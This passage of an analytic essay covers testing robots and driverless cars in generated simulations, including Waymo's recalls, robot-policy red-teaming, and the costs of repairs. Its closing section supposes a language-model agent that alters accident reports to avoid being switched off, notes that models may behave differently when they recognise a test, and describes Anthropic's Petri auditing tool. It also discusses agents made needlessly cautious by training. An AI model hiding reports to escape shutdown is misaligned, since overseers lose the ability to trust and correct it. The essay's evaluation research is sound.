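Waymo, the driverless taxi company, made this case in February 2026 when it announced *The Waymo World Model*. The model builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates realistic scenes a user can move through. Waymo says most companies in its industry train their simulators only on data from their own cars. Genie 3 was trained on a very large and diverse set of videos, and Waymo trained it further to also produce readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Engineers can change a scene by describing it in words, moving the roads and other traffic,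 or making the car drive differently from how it drove in a recording. They can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have sensed in the same place.

The examples included a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume, and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Waymo said the model can show situations its fleet has never observed. If so, it overcomes a limitation of systems such as RCG, which can choose only among paths that a predictor already generates. But Waymo published no validation figures with the announcement, so outsiders can't tell how often a car behaves in these scenes as it would on a real road.

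Control by language also complicates the idea of support. A generator that can draw an elephant on request may still not produce one in a long search if no prompt calls for it. In practice, the developer's test covers only the scenes that her prompts produce. The distant stove is easy to describe in a prompt, but she would still have to think of it or use a program that varies the prompts widely enough to include it.

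Video from the web won't give her reliable frequencies either. People film tornadoes and elephants because they are unusual, and hardly anyone films a quiet kitchen. A model trained on such video could enormously widen the range of scenarios but, like RCG's crash footage, it would not be enough on its own to rank failures.

### Checking a video model against real robots

The best published test of the claim comes from robotics. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, December 2025) compared a video model's predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. The team tested eight versions of the robots' control program, called policies, on five pick-and-place tasks.

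Veo is Google DeepMind's video generator. The team trained it further on robot recordings. Given a picture of the scene and a series of planned arm positions, it now generates video of what should happen next from four cameras at once. The robot's policy takes the generated video as input and outputs the next movements, Veo generates the result, and this repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and decide whether the robot succeeded.

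In ordinary scenes, similar to those in the training data, the simulator ranked the eight policies accurately. To test it on unfamiliar scenes, the team used an image editor to change the picture from the overhead camera, and a version of Veo to fill in the other three views. They then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects, as closely as they could, and ran five of the policies in them. They made four kinds of change. For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the simulator predicted these effects:

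| Change | Example | Predicted loss of success |
|---|---|---|
| Small distractor | A soft toy 3 to 4 inches in size | Among the smallest |
| Large distractor | A soft toy 10 to 12 inches in size | Among the smallest |
| Background | A red, green or blue cloth | Larger |
| Object to be handled | A pink kitchen brush instead of a banana | Largest |

The real trials supported this order. Across the four kinds of change, the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, and the rank violation was 0.06. To calculate the rank violation, the team took the largest real difference in success rate between each condition and any other that the simulator had ranked on the wrong side of it, or zero if there were none, and then averaged these values. For example, if the simulator swapped two conditions whose real success rates differed by 12 percentage points and ordered the rest correctly,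 the rank violation would be (0.12 + 0.12 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.06.

These results are encouraging because the toys and objects were not in the policies' training data, yet the simulator could still predict which changes would hurt performance. But the correlation rests on only four points, and two unrelated sets of random numbers would show one at least that strong, in either direction, about one time in seven. The team also compared policies with one another under each change, and the predictions matched well for backgrounds and distractors. With unfamiliar objects, every policy did so badly that there was little difference between them to predict.

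The simulator also predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved, in both ordinary and edited scenes. A developer can still use it to find out which of two policies is better, but she can't use its figure for P_fail without correcting it. Some of the failures in her archive may also come from errors in the simulator. The team shows one video in which an object appears from nowhere while the robot is handling something else.

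The testers dealt with this partly by repeating failures on real hardware. In one simulated scene, they told the robot to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, they told it to close a laptop, and it closed it with scissors still on the keyboard. When they set up similar scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways. For failures like these, a realistic-looking generator helped the testers find real problems with the robot without anyone getting hurt in the search.

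The team says that contact with objects, especially small ones, is still hard to simulate. They hope to generate consistent video for a minute or more, automate the scoring and make the simulation more efficient. Both run length and contact matter for the kitchen robot. Lifting a pot, crossing the room and running out of strength could easily take more than eight seconds. The simulator also works from pictures and planned arm positions, and the weight of water in a steel pot can't be seen from outside. Unless the simulator has learned what overloaded arms look like, it might show the arm reaching the stove as planned, still holding the pot. A generator can therefore miss the failure even when the distant stove is well within its support.

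### The night the traffic lights failed

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer.

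Waymo (2026) later gave the California Public Utilities Commission a timeline. Some signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above the usual number. Answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area, and they stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or longer. In more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. The total includes stops for ordinary traffic, and one car could stop several times. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, which is nearly twice as many as Waymo had in the area.

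Cars that can each cross a dark junction may together bring traffic to a halt if they make more requests than staff can answer. Suppose 800 cars are on the road and ten people answer their requests, taking 30 seconds over each, so that they can handle 1,200 an hour. If each moving car makes one request an hour, the staff can keep up. If each makes two, a queue grows until 200 cars are waiting, for about ten minutes each, because the 600 still moving then make exactly 1,200 requests an hour. At three requests an hour, 400 cars are waiting, for about 20 minutes each. Each car is still as good at crossing a junction as before, and a test of one car with the same ten people would never produce a queue.

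These numbers are invented, and the real ones aren't public. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined at a March 2026 hearing to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars, so outsiders can't work out how large a surge the staff could have handled.

The queue affected more than the passengers. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold.

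Some experts first thought the cars had lost their mobile connections, but Waymo later attributed the delays to the number of requests. The robotics professor Missy Cummings told Axios for *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that this was "not an edge case" because California often loses power. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when it was starting out, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

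The scenario was familiar to Waymo, which had records of dark traffic signals. Those records would have been reassuring, because they came from outages in which fewer cars requested help at once. A fleet can also grow so quickly that its records become out of date. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) calculates that Waymo's US fleet grew by close to 90 per cent in roughly eight months.

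Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to tell its cars that a region has lost power so that they request help less often, which should help in the next blackout. But cars can also obstruct each other without any queue for remote help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith described robotaxis blocking other robotaxis during the blackout, and wrote that a system which treats each car as independent may struggle to clear such a jam. On 4 July 2026, a line of Waymos sat behind a disabled one instead of driving around it, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Waymo blamed extreme congestion. The Next Web also reports a failure at another company, Baidu, where a system malfunction in April 2026 froze more than 100 robotaxis in traffic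 in Wuhan.

### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo reported the incident to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove on. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, they might slow for such water without stopping.

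Two months earlier, Waymo had shown a flooded cul-de-sac in a demonstration video of its simulator. The public documents do not show whether it had also run simulated tests on faster flooded roads, such as a 40 mph road, or, if it had, what the simulated car did. They therefore do not establish that the simulator was useless or that Waymo failed to use it.

They do show that the car detected the water and then made a bad decision, so generating convincing floods would not have been enough to prevent the accident. A search would have found the failure only if it combined a flood with a fast road, the simulated car responded as the real one did, and the requirement counted slowing down as a failure instead of accepting any reaction to the water.

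Waymo first responded by narrowing the car's operational design domain. On the day of the incident, it changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. NHTSA told Waymo in a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that it still had to file a description of the final remedy.

Such restrictions depend on knowing where flooding will occur. In May 2026, Waymo paused service in five southern cities because its cars had trouble avoiding flooded streets. In November, it suspended its Bay Area service during a storm. By then, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, one of its cars had temporarily blocked a flooded junction in San Francisco and another was disabled on a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard.

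Some later recalls concerned much more ordinary conditions. In June 2026, NHTSA (2026) announced a recall of 3,871 of Waymo's driving systems because they might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that it had updated the software to recognise these zones better and had begun to return to freeways on 25 June. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones, and Waymo stopped using freeways across the country. It then filed two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over police officers who direct traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488.

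Waymo's records almost certainly included closed lanes by November, since it had issued a recall over closed construction zones five months before. A shortage of examples is therefore unlikely to fully explain its November recall over closed freeway lanes. The other November recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signals and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Officers directing traffic and blocked views are both familiar, and a generator could plausibly produce either one, but a search might need a long time to combine them at the moment when it matters.

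### Three ways to miss a failure

People often explain a missed failure by saying the simulator didn't cover it. This can mean three different things, and each calls for different work.

The generator may be unable to produce the scenario, such as a distant stove when none of the recorded kitchens has one. The developer then needs more varied data or a broader model, and web-scale video is most useful in this case.

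The search may also miss a scenario that the generator can produce. The developer might have a video model that can draw any kitchen she describes, but use all her simulations on small changes to typical ones. A broader generator can make this worse, because the same number of simulations has to cover more possibilities. She needs a better search, such as the archive that reserves a cell for distracted users with distant stoves, or more time to search.

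The test may also include too few agents to produce the failure. Suppose a care home buys four kitchen robots, each programmed to wait whenever something is in front of the stove. If two of them approach from opposite sides, both may wait indefinitely. A test with one robot would never show this, however many kitchens it included. The developer has to simulate several robots together, along with any help desk or software update they share.

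The blackout belongs mainly here. A tester who made a single simulated car wait ten minutes for an answer would have seen it block the junction, but nothing in a one-car simulation would have prompted her to try so long a wait. The probability of a long wait depends on how many other cars are asking, so it can't be estimated from records of single cars in quiet conditions. The requirement also has to be broader, because a rule that no car may hit anything doesn't limit how long an ambulance can be stuck behind one.

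After an accident, a developer who has the recording can often find out what her test lacked. She can start with a method from Bau and colleagues, who, besides counting objects, searched for internal values that would make the GAN reproduce real photographs as closely as possible. Whatever was missing from a reproduction was something the GAN had trouble generating. The developer can likewise try to make her generator reproduce the kitchen where the pot fell. If the stove keeps appearing next to the sink when the real one was elsewhere, she has probably found a limit of the generator.

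Even a well-reproduced kitchen may be one that the generator would never produce unaided, because Bau and colleagues adjusted values partway through the network, which gives the search more freedom than changing only the latent vector would. The developer should therefore check that some ordinary latent vector or prompt leads to it. If one does, she runs the robot in the reproduced kitchen. If the robot drops the pot, the search missed a failure it could have found. If it carries the pot safely, something about the real accident is missing from the simulation, such as the weight of the water, a second robot, or a person who took too long to answer a question.

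Waymo could run this kind of check on the San Antonio flood, but outsiders don't have the recording or the simulator. They also can't use a few recalls to estimate how much of deployment is off-support. Recalls leave out the many strange scenes that the cars handled well, and the blackout shows that a serious failure can occur in scenes that each car can handle. Estimating the off-support share would require logs of ordinary use, including days when nothing went wrong.

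## What is gained and lost by fixing failures found in unrealistic scenarios

The developer of the kitchen robot has forty simulations in which it drops a pot, but no reliable figure for how often such kitchens occur. She wouldn't need that figure if fixing these failures also made the robot better in ordinary kitchens, because the work would be worthwhile anyway, but she would want it before starting if the fixes made the robot worse there. Researchers have looked for both effects, first in programs that label images and more recently in robots.

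### What image classifiers gain

People who work on images picture realistic images as a thin, curved surface, called the manifold, inside the space of all possible pixel arrangements. Some changes to an image stay on this surface, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8. Others move off it, such as adding faint noise to a background that is black in every real example. In this field, "off-manifold" is the usual word for off-support.

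Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, asked how each kind of failure relates to a classifier's accuracy on new images. For an ordinary attack, they changed an image's pixels, within a small limit, until the classifier mislabeled it. For an on-manifold attack, they trained a separate generator for each class of image, found the latent vector for a test image, and changed that vector instead. A generator trained only on 5s should still produce 5s, so the correct label should stay the same. They also made a dataset of letters from 1,000 fonts, rotated and stretched by known amounts, for which they knew the surface exactly.

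Ordinary attacks left the surface almost at right angles. Failures on the surface, called on-manifold failures, also existed but were much harder to find. Stutz and colleagues concluded that resisting on-manifold attacks is essentially the same as generalising well, and that training on such failures makes a classifier more accurate on new images. Resistance to ordinary attacks was separate from generalisation, since more training data made a classifier more accurate without changing its resistance to those attacks.

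This result supports the case for realistic searches. If the same holds for robots, a failure inside the generator's support is an example of the mistakes the robot will make in ordinary homes, and fixing it helps there too. Fixing a failure outside the support helps only if somebody encounters it. But the result also means that good performance in ordinary kitchens is no evidence of how the robot will perform in strange ones.

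Four years later, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, compared the two kinds of attack on larger datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a big collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained classifiers in four ways and measured the percentage of images each labelled correctly:

| Training | CIFAR-10: no attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack | ImageNet: no attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
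|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.8 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| With pixel attacks | 80.7 | 50.2 | 8.5 | 73.3 | 38.9 | 7.2 |
| With latent attacks | 78.9 | 3.2 | 26.7 | 78.1 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| With both | 79.2 | 49.8 | 28.5 | 78.0 | 37.9 | 20.5 |

Xiao and colleagues concluded that on-manifold attacks succeed more often. The table supports this for CIFAR-10, but against ordinarily trained classifiers the pixel attack was slightly stronger on ImageNet and clearly stronger on handwritten digits. The comparison is also uneven, because one attack's limit applies to pixels and the other's to latent numbers. A second experiment used the same limit for two attacks, one that changed images only in the 500 directions in which the CIFAR-10 training images vary most, and one that changed them only in the 500 in which they vary least. An ordinarily trained classifier got 12 per cent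 right under the first attack and 22 per cent under the second, so changes that resembled real variation did more damage for their size.

For the developer, the more important result is that training against one kind of attack gave little protection against the other. She shouldn't expect fixing every failure her generator can produce to also prevent failures with the distant stove. On-manifold training also didn't reliably improve ordinary accuracy, although Stutz and colleagues' result suggests it would. It raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points on ImageNet but lowered it by 12.9 on CIFAR-10.

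*Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) reports that the generalisation score of one detector of AI-generated images rose from 79.19 to 94.63 after training on failures found by changing an image generator's random input. Training on pixel changes helped much less. This is an unusually favourable case for on-manifold training, though, because the detector's job is to recognise what generators produce, whereas the kitchen robot has to work in real kitchens.

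### Recreating simulated failures on a real arm

A robot's failure in simulation may not happen on real hardware. In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) checked this for a task where a person sticks labels on packages while a robot arm stamps them. The arm guesses which package the person is reaching for and goes to a different one.

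Each simulated run took a couple of minutes, so Bhatt and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how a run would go. They searched for varied scenarios in which the network predicted the pair would do badly, then ran those in the full simulator. They added the results to the network's training data, which corrected the errors that the search had exploited. In a separate joystick task, this method found failures even when the simulated user steered almost perfectly and the objects were far apart. An older quality-diversity method had found none under those conditions.

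They then recreated four of the failures on a real robot arm, with a person copying the simulated human's movements. In one, the robot guessed too late which package the person wanted, went to the same one, and had to travel all the way back to another. In a second, it guessed correctly, but its straight path brought the arm close to hitting itself or reaching its joint limits, so it had to stop and plan a new route.

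So the failures were not just errors in the simulator. But this doesn't show how often they will happen, and Bhatt and colleagues claim only that they will happen if users act in a certain way. They explain that because the failures are so rare, a study in which people behaved freely would need very many participants. The staged scenes that followed the red-teaming in Veo also don't show how often failures will happen.

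The search also exposed mistakes in the simulator. For example, the real arm could reach some positions that the simulated arm couldn't, because of small errors in the file that describes the robot. Correcting a mistake like this is worthwhile no matter how rare the scenario that revealed it, because the correction makes every later simulation more accurate.

### Training on environments the robot sometimes solves

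*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of whether fixing failures found in unrealistic scenarios helps. The robot policies it tests take camera images and a written instruction as input and output movements. Its method, Q-DEG, searches for environments in which a policy often fails, then trains the policy on its own successes in those environments.

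Each environment is a set of 25 numbers that specify the positions of the objects, the camera and the light, and the colours of the table and its reflections. The search can make the instruction false, for example by moving the bowl away from the plate when the task is to pick up the bowl next to the plate. A repair program then moves the objects just close enough together to make the instruction true again. The policy then attempts the task four times in each environment. Q-DEG archives each environment according to the policy's internal activity at the start, so that the archive covers scenes the policy processes differently.

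For each environment that the policy solved at least once but not every time, Zhao and colleagues kept the shortest successful run. They trained the policy to imitate these runs, and mixed in 10 per cent of its original training data so that it would forget less. The table shows percentage success rates in simulation. The hard environments come from three searches, and the figures are averages over the three sets that the researchers held back from training.

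| Policy | Ordinary tasks: before | After | Hard environments: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 96.8 | 89.6 | 37.3 | 44.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2 | 93.8 | 49.7 | 74.4 |
| π0.5 | 98.4 | 95.6 | 56.8 | 76.0 |

The largest gain was for π0.5 in the environments Q-DEG had found, where the success rate rose from 38.0 to 81.8 per cent. In the corresponding environments for π0-FAST, it rose only from 54.8 to 56.1 per cent.

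Every policy got worse at its ordinary tasks. Zhao and colleagues consider the loss minor compared with the gains, but that depends on how often the robot meets hard environments. If they make up a share s of its work and all failures are equally bad, the training helps when

s × (gain in hard environments) > (1 − s) × (loss on ordinary tasks).

For OpenVLA-OFT, s has to be above 9 per cent, and for π0.5 above 13 per cent. For π0-FAST, it has to be above 49 per cent, so a buyer whose kitchen is usually ordinary should prefer the untrained version of that model. The loss can be much larger if the training environments are less varied. When Zhao and colleagues generated the environments by random variation around the usual settings, π0-FAST's success on ordinary tasks fell from 96.8 to 68.6 per cent.

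Policies trained in simulation were also tested on a real arm, where they had to move the gripper around the rim of the correct bowl within three minutes, in 20 trials on each of two tasks. The version trained with Q-DEG did better than the original and the versions trained with other searches. The other versions often moved to the same wrong place again and again, such as an empty patch of table beside the bowl. But a policy that succeeds half the time on average could easily score anywhere from 6 to 14 out of 20, so only large differences between versions are good evidence that one is better.

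Q-DEG gives an environment a failure score of zero if the policy fails all four attempts. Such an environment provides no success to imitate, and perhaps no policy could solve it. Zhao and colleagues also tried choosing the 25 numbers evenly across their valid range. The resulting environments were diverse, but the policies failed in them so consistently that 3,200 runs of π0-FAST yielded no environment that it solved on some attempts and failed on others.

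This is a sensible way to collect training examples but a poor way to decide which failures matter. If the kitchen robot drops a full pot every time the stove is far away, Q-DEG would score that kitchen zero and search elsewhere. Four attempts are also too few to tell hard environments from impossible ones, because a policy that succeeds one time in ten will fail all four about 66 per cent of the time.

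### Separating the agent's errors from impossible tasks

A developer can check whether an unsolved environment is impossible by running a different program on it. AIProbe, a tool introduced in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025), does this. It divides the range of each environment setting into equal intervals, samples from every interval to generate varied environments, and then creates tasks with a starting state and a goal.

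AIProbe next gives each task to a planner, which can take the same actions as the agent but doesn't use the agent's training or model of the world. The planner tries sequences of actions in the simulator, backing up when one leads to an unsafe state, until it reaches the goal or a set search depth. If it finds no solution, a more exhaustive search checks whether the task is impossible. When the planner succeeds and the agent fails, AIProbe counts the failure as an agent error. When neither search finds a safe solution, it reports that the environment is unsuitable for the agent.

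In one test, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping in lava. About 6,800 of every 10,000 generated tasks had no solution, and the sound version of the agent solved all the rest. Without the planner, the developer would have had to investigate 6,800 failures that no repair to the agent could fix. The same tests could also reveal a real fault, since versions of the agent with a faulty model of the lava failed about 2,100 of the roughly 3,200 solvable tasks. In another test, where three agents had to spread out to three landmarks without colliding, the tool attributed about 98 failures per 10,000 tasks to the agents and about 48 to the environment.

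Impossible tasks can still matter to a buyer. If the kitchen robot's arm is too weak to carry a full pot to a distant stove by any route, better software won't help, but the developer has learned where she shouldn't sell the robot or what it should refuse to lift. AIProbe therefore reports such environments instead of discarding them.

The planner may succeed where the agent couldn't, though, because it can try an action, see the result and go back. This lets it avoid dangers that the agent's sensors wouldn't show. In the earlier example of a dark patch that could be a shadow or a sleeping cat, the planner would find a safe path in both kitchens, but a robot that can't tell a shadow from a cat might not. Before treating a failure as a flaw in the robot, the developer should check that the robot had enough information to choose the safe action.

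### The cost of bad tests

After the unrestricted search, somebody also has to spend time working out which failures are real before anyone changes the robot. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) examined three programs that generate test images for classifiers, and judged an average of 42 per cent of the images invalid. They warn that developers who have to sort through so many invalid images may stop using the programs.

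Invalid tests can also make testing look more thorough than it was. Some testers measure neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test switches on. Dola and colleagues tested a small digit classifier with 52 units. A hundred valid images switched on 36 of them, and adding a hundred invalid images brought the total to 42, raising coverage from 69 to 81 per cent. A developer aiming for high coverage could therefore reach it by generating invalid inputs.

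However, Dola and colleagues used a generative model to decide which images were invalid. They trained it on the same data as the classifier and rejected any image it couldn't reproduce well. An image of a distant stove might fail this test as easily as one of a stove on the ceiling.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, compared this check and a similar one with human judgement. They used five test generators and three tasks: recognising handwritten digits, house numbers and objects in photographs. They recruited 220 people online to judge the images, and counted an image as valid if people could confidently give it a label from the task. The automated checks classed 84 per cent of the images as valid and matched the human judgements 78 per cent of the time.

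The disagreements were concentrated in images that looked unlike the training data. One generator, DeepXplore, often left handwritten digits on a background that was no longer completely black. Dola and colleagues' check matched people's judgements on only 10 of 93 such images, and rejected 65 that people could read. Another generator turned house numbers into black-and-white outlines. The check rejected all of these, although people considered 61 per cent of them valid. DeepXplore was also one of the programs behind the 42 per cent figure, so some of the images it counts were probably strange but readable. A developer who filters her results this way may throw out the failures she ran an unrestricted search to find.

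Realistic generators produce false failures of a different kind. A program called Sinvad searches a generator's latent space for images that a classifier gets wrong. Riccio and Tonella started it from house numbers showing a 5. People judged 90 per cent of the resulting images valid, but only 9 per cent of those still showed a 5. The program counted an error whenever the classifier answered anything other than 5, even if the picture now clearly showed a 1. Across all five generators in the study, only 38 per cent of the valid house-number images kept their original label. The same could happen with generated kitchens. If the generator moves the pot onto the stove, the robot is right to do nothing, but a test that requires it to lift the pot will record a failure.

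People can catch many of these mistakes with reasonable effort. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes work with a company that uses photographs to look for faults in power-grid equipment. The company had pictures from South Korea and wanted to know how its software would do in a Canadian winter, so it added artificial snow to them. Ghobari and colleagues' program compares each altered picture with the original on 13 measures. It decides the clear cases, passes the doubtful ones to a person, and learns from that person's answers. On average, 97 per cent of its decisions were correct.

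The white-out was classed as invalid because even an expert couldn't see a fault through it. But white-outs happen in Canada, and one is a fair test if the software can report that it can't see. Similarly, a pot out of reach is a fair test for a robot that is allowed to call the user over.

The developer can also reduce the number of bad tests by keeping the generator closer to its typical output, but this narrows the search. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, moved each latent vector w towards the average vector w̄:

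w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

At ψ = 1 nothing changes, and smaller values pull every image towards the average. On handwritten digits, lowering ψ to 0.6 raised the share of images that people accepted from 44 to 80 per cent, but a measure of how much the accepted images differed fell from 0.194 to 0.152. Suppose the distance between stove and sink changed in proportion to the latent vector and averaged one metre.Using the same ψ of 0.6 would then move a stove from four metres away to 2.8. The developer would have fewer nonsensical kitchens to review, but she might no longer find the failure with the dropped pot.

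### What a repaired agent does worse

Q-DEG shows that an agent can get worse at familiar tasks when it trains on hard ones. The agent can also become too cautious. Waymo's confirmation checks, for example, were meant as a precaution but left cars blocking dark junctions during the blackout. A developer who tests only whether the repaired agent avoids accidents will miss both problems.

Training on failures can cause needless caution even if every training scenario is possible, because it changes how often the agent sees each scenario. Suppose the robot works in a home with a distant stove and can't tell whether a closed steel pot is full. It can ask the user to check, and one spill is as bad as 50 needless questions, so it should ask only if the chance of a full pot is above one in 50. In real homes of this kind, the pot is full at one meal in 100, so asking isn't worthwhile. But if half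 the pots in training were full, because the search kept producing scenarios with full pots, the robot will learn to ask every time, and 99 of every 100 questions it asks at home will be needless.

The developer could correct this by making full pots count for less in training, but she would need to know how common they are in use. A better repair would let the robot weigh the pot before it sets off. It could then tell full pots from empty ones and respond correctly to both, so the mix of scenarios in its training would matter much less. When the developer doesn't know how common each scenario is, it is therefore safer to give an agent information it lacked than to only make it more reluctant to act.

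### When a repair pays for itself

To compare these costs with the benefit, suppose that a repair costs $200,000, each accident does $1 million of harm, and customers will use the robot 50 million times in all. If the dangerous scenario occurs in a fraction p of uses and always causes an accident until the developer repairs the robot, the repair prevents 50 million × p × $1 million of harm. It breaks even at

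p = $200,000 / (50,000,000 × $1,000,000) = 4 × 10⁻⁹.

So the repair is worth its cost if the scenario occurs more than 4 times per billion uses. At exactly that rate, the developer should expect 0.2 accidents over the product's life. There is an 82 per cent chance that none will happen, so the absence of accidents wouldn't show that she wasted the money.

Now suppose that the repaired robot stops needlessly at one use in 100, and each stop costs the user 50 cents' worth of time. The 500,000 stops cost $250,000, which brings the total to $450,000 and raises the break-even rate to 9 per billion. Other assumptions move it further:

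| Repair | Break-even rate per billion uses |
|---|---|
| $200,000, no side effects | 4 |
| The same, with $250,000 of needless stops | 9 |
| The same, but it prevents only half the accidents | 18 |
| A simple software rule for $10,000, no side effects | 0.2 |

A repair's value depends on the total rate of all the accidents it would prevent. A rule that makes the robot put the pot down when the arm nears its force limit would help with distant stoves, heavier pots and pans of frying oil. Even if the scenario that revealed the weakness is absurd, such as a stove ten metres away, the repair would be worthwhile if the same weakness causes accidents in more likely kitchens. A repair that only teaches the robot to recognise stoves ten metres away wouldn't prevent those accidents. The developer should find out why the robot failed before she decides that a strange scenario doesn't matter.

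If someone is trying to cause the accident, even one success in 50 million uses is a rate of 20 per billion, higher than every figure in the table. But the repair may not work against such a person. KataGo's defences stopped the attacks they were trained on but failed against slightly different ones.

### Why a generator can't supply the rate

The developer now needs to know whether the scenario occurs more or less often than 4 or 9 times per billion uses, and she can't get this from her generator. If she drew scenarios from it at random, she would need about 750 million draws without seeing this one to be 95 per cent confident that its rate is below 4 per billion. That is 15 times as many draws as the robot will have uses. Importance sampling might require far fewer, but either method would only measure how often the generator produces the scenario, which may have little to do with how often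 it happens in homes.

Suppose the generator learned from a million recorded meals. If the dangerous scenario occurs once per billion uses, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that the records contain no example of it. If it occurs 100 times per billion, the chance is still about 90 per cent. A lack of examples therefore barely helps to distinguish the two rates, although the repair would prevent $50,000 of harm in the first case and $5 million in the second. The probability the generator gives the scenario depends mainly on how it fills the gaps between its records, and two equally good generators could fill them very differently.

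A much better generator would have the same problem. Suppose it misses only one in a million of the scenarios that occur in deployment and produces the others at their correct frequencies. It would then miss 1,000 scenarios per billion uses. If just one in 250 of these is the dangerous one, or 4 per billion uses, the repair breaks even. To show that the generator misses fewer than 4 scenarios per billion in total, the developer would have to check about 750 million real scenarios and find that the generator could produce every one.

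She can get a better estimate by measuring each part of the accident separately. Perhaps one home in 10,000 has a stove far enough away, and users leave the pot full at one meal in 25,000. If the two are unrelated, they coincide 4 times per billion meals. But people with large kitchens may be more easily distracted because they have further to walk. If they leave the pot full ten times as often as other people, the rate is 40 per billion, and the repair is clearly worth making despite the needless stops.

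She can check this by looking for homes with distant stoves and counting the forgotten pots there, which is much quicker than waiting for such homes to turn up in a random sample. If she watched 100 of these homes for 75 days, with one meal cooked a day in each, and found no forgotten pots, she could be 95 per cent confident that the overall rate was below 40 per billion. To be equally confident that it was below 4 per billion, she would have to watch the same homes for about two years without finding one.

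## When the tested agent can tell that a scenario is artificial

If the kitchen robot's arm can't hold a full pot at long reach, it will drop the pot in a laboratory as readily as in a home. But a language model reads the scenario as text, and if the text looks like a test, the model may respond to being tested as well as to the task. An unrealistic scenario can therefore change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. This is an argument for realistic tests that doesn't depend on how often the scenario occurs.

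Suppose the robot's maker also uses a language-model agent to read customers' accident reports and enter them in a safety log. The agent must never alter or omit a report. The developer wants to know whether it would break this rule under pressure, for instance after reading a manager's message that one more accident this month will get the agent switched off.

### How one language model tests another

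In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool for such tests. The tester writes a seed instruction, a short description of what to try, such as "see whether the agent hides an accident to avoid being replaced". A language model called the auditor turns the seed into a scenario. It writes the agent's instructions, plays the manager and the customers, and makes up a result whenever the agent opens a file or sends a message. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Another model, the judge, scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic first applied 111 seeds to 14 models. The second version has 181 seeds. Two auditors each run every seed and three judges each score every transcript, which produces 362 transcripts and 1,086 sets of scores for each model tested.

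The auditor generates the scenarios, so its habits limit the search. It learned from human-written text, and writers leave out most of what doesn't matter to the story. A real safety log might hold 3,000 entries, mostly about cracked lids and late deliveries, with some dates missing and some customers entered twice. An auditor inventing that log may write five tidy messages, all about the accident. The seed adds to this tendency because it names one behaviour, so nearly everything the auditor makes up will serve to elicit it.

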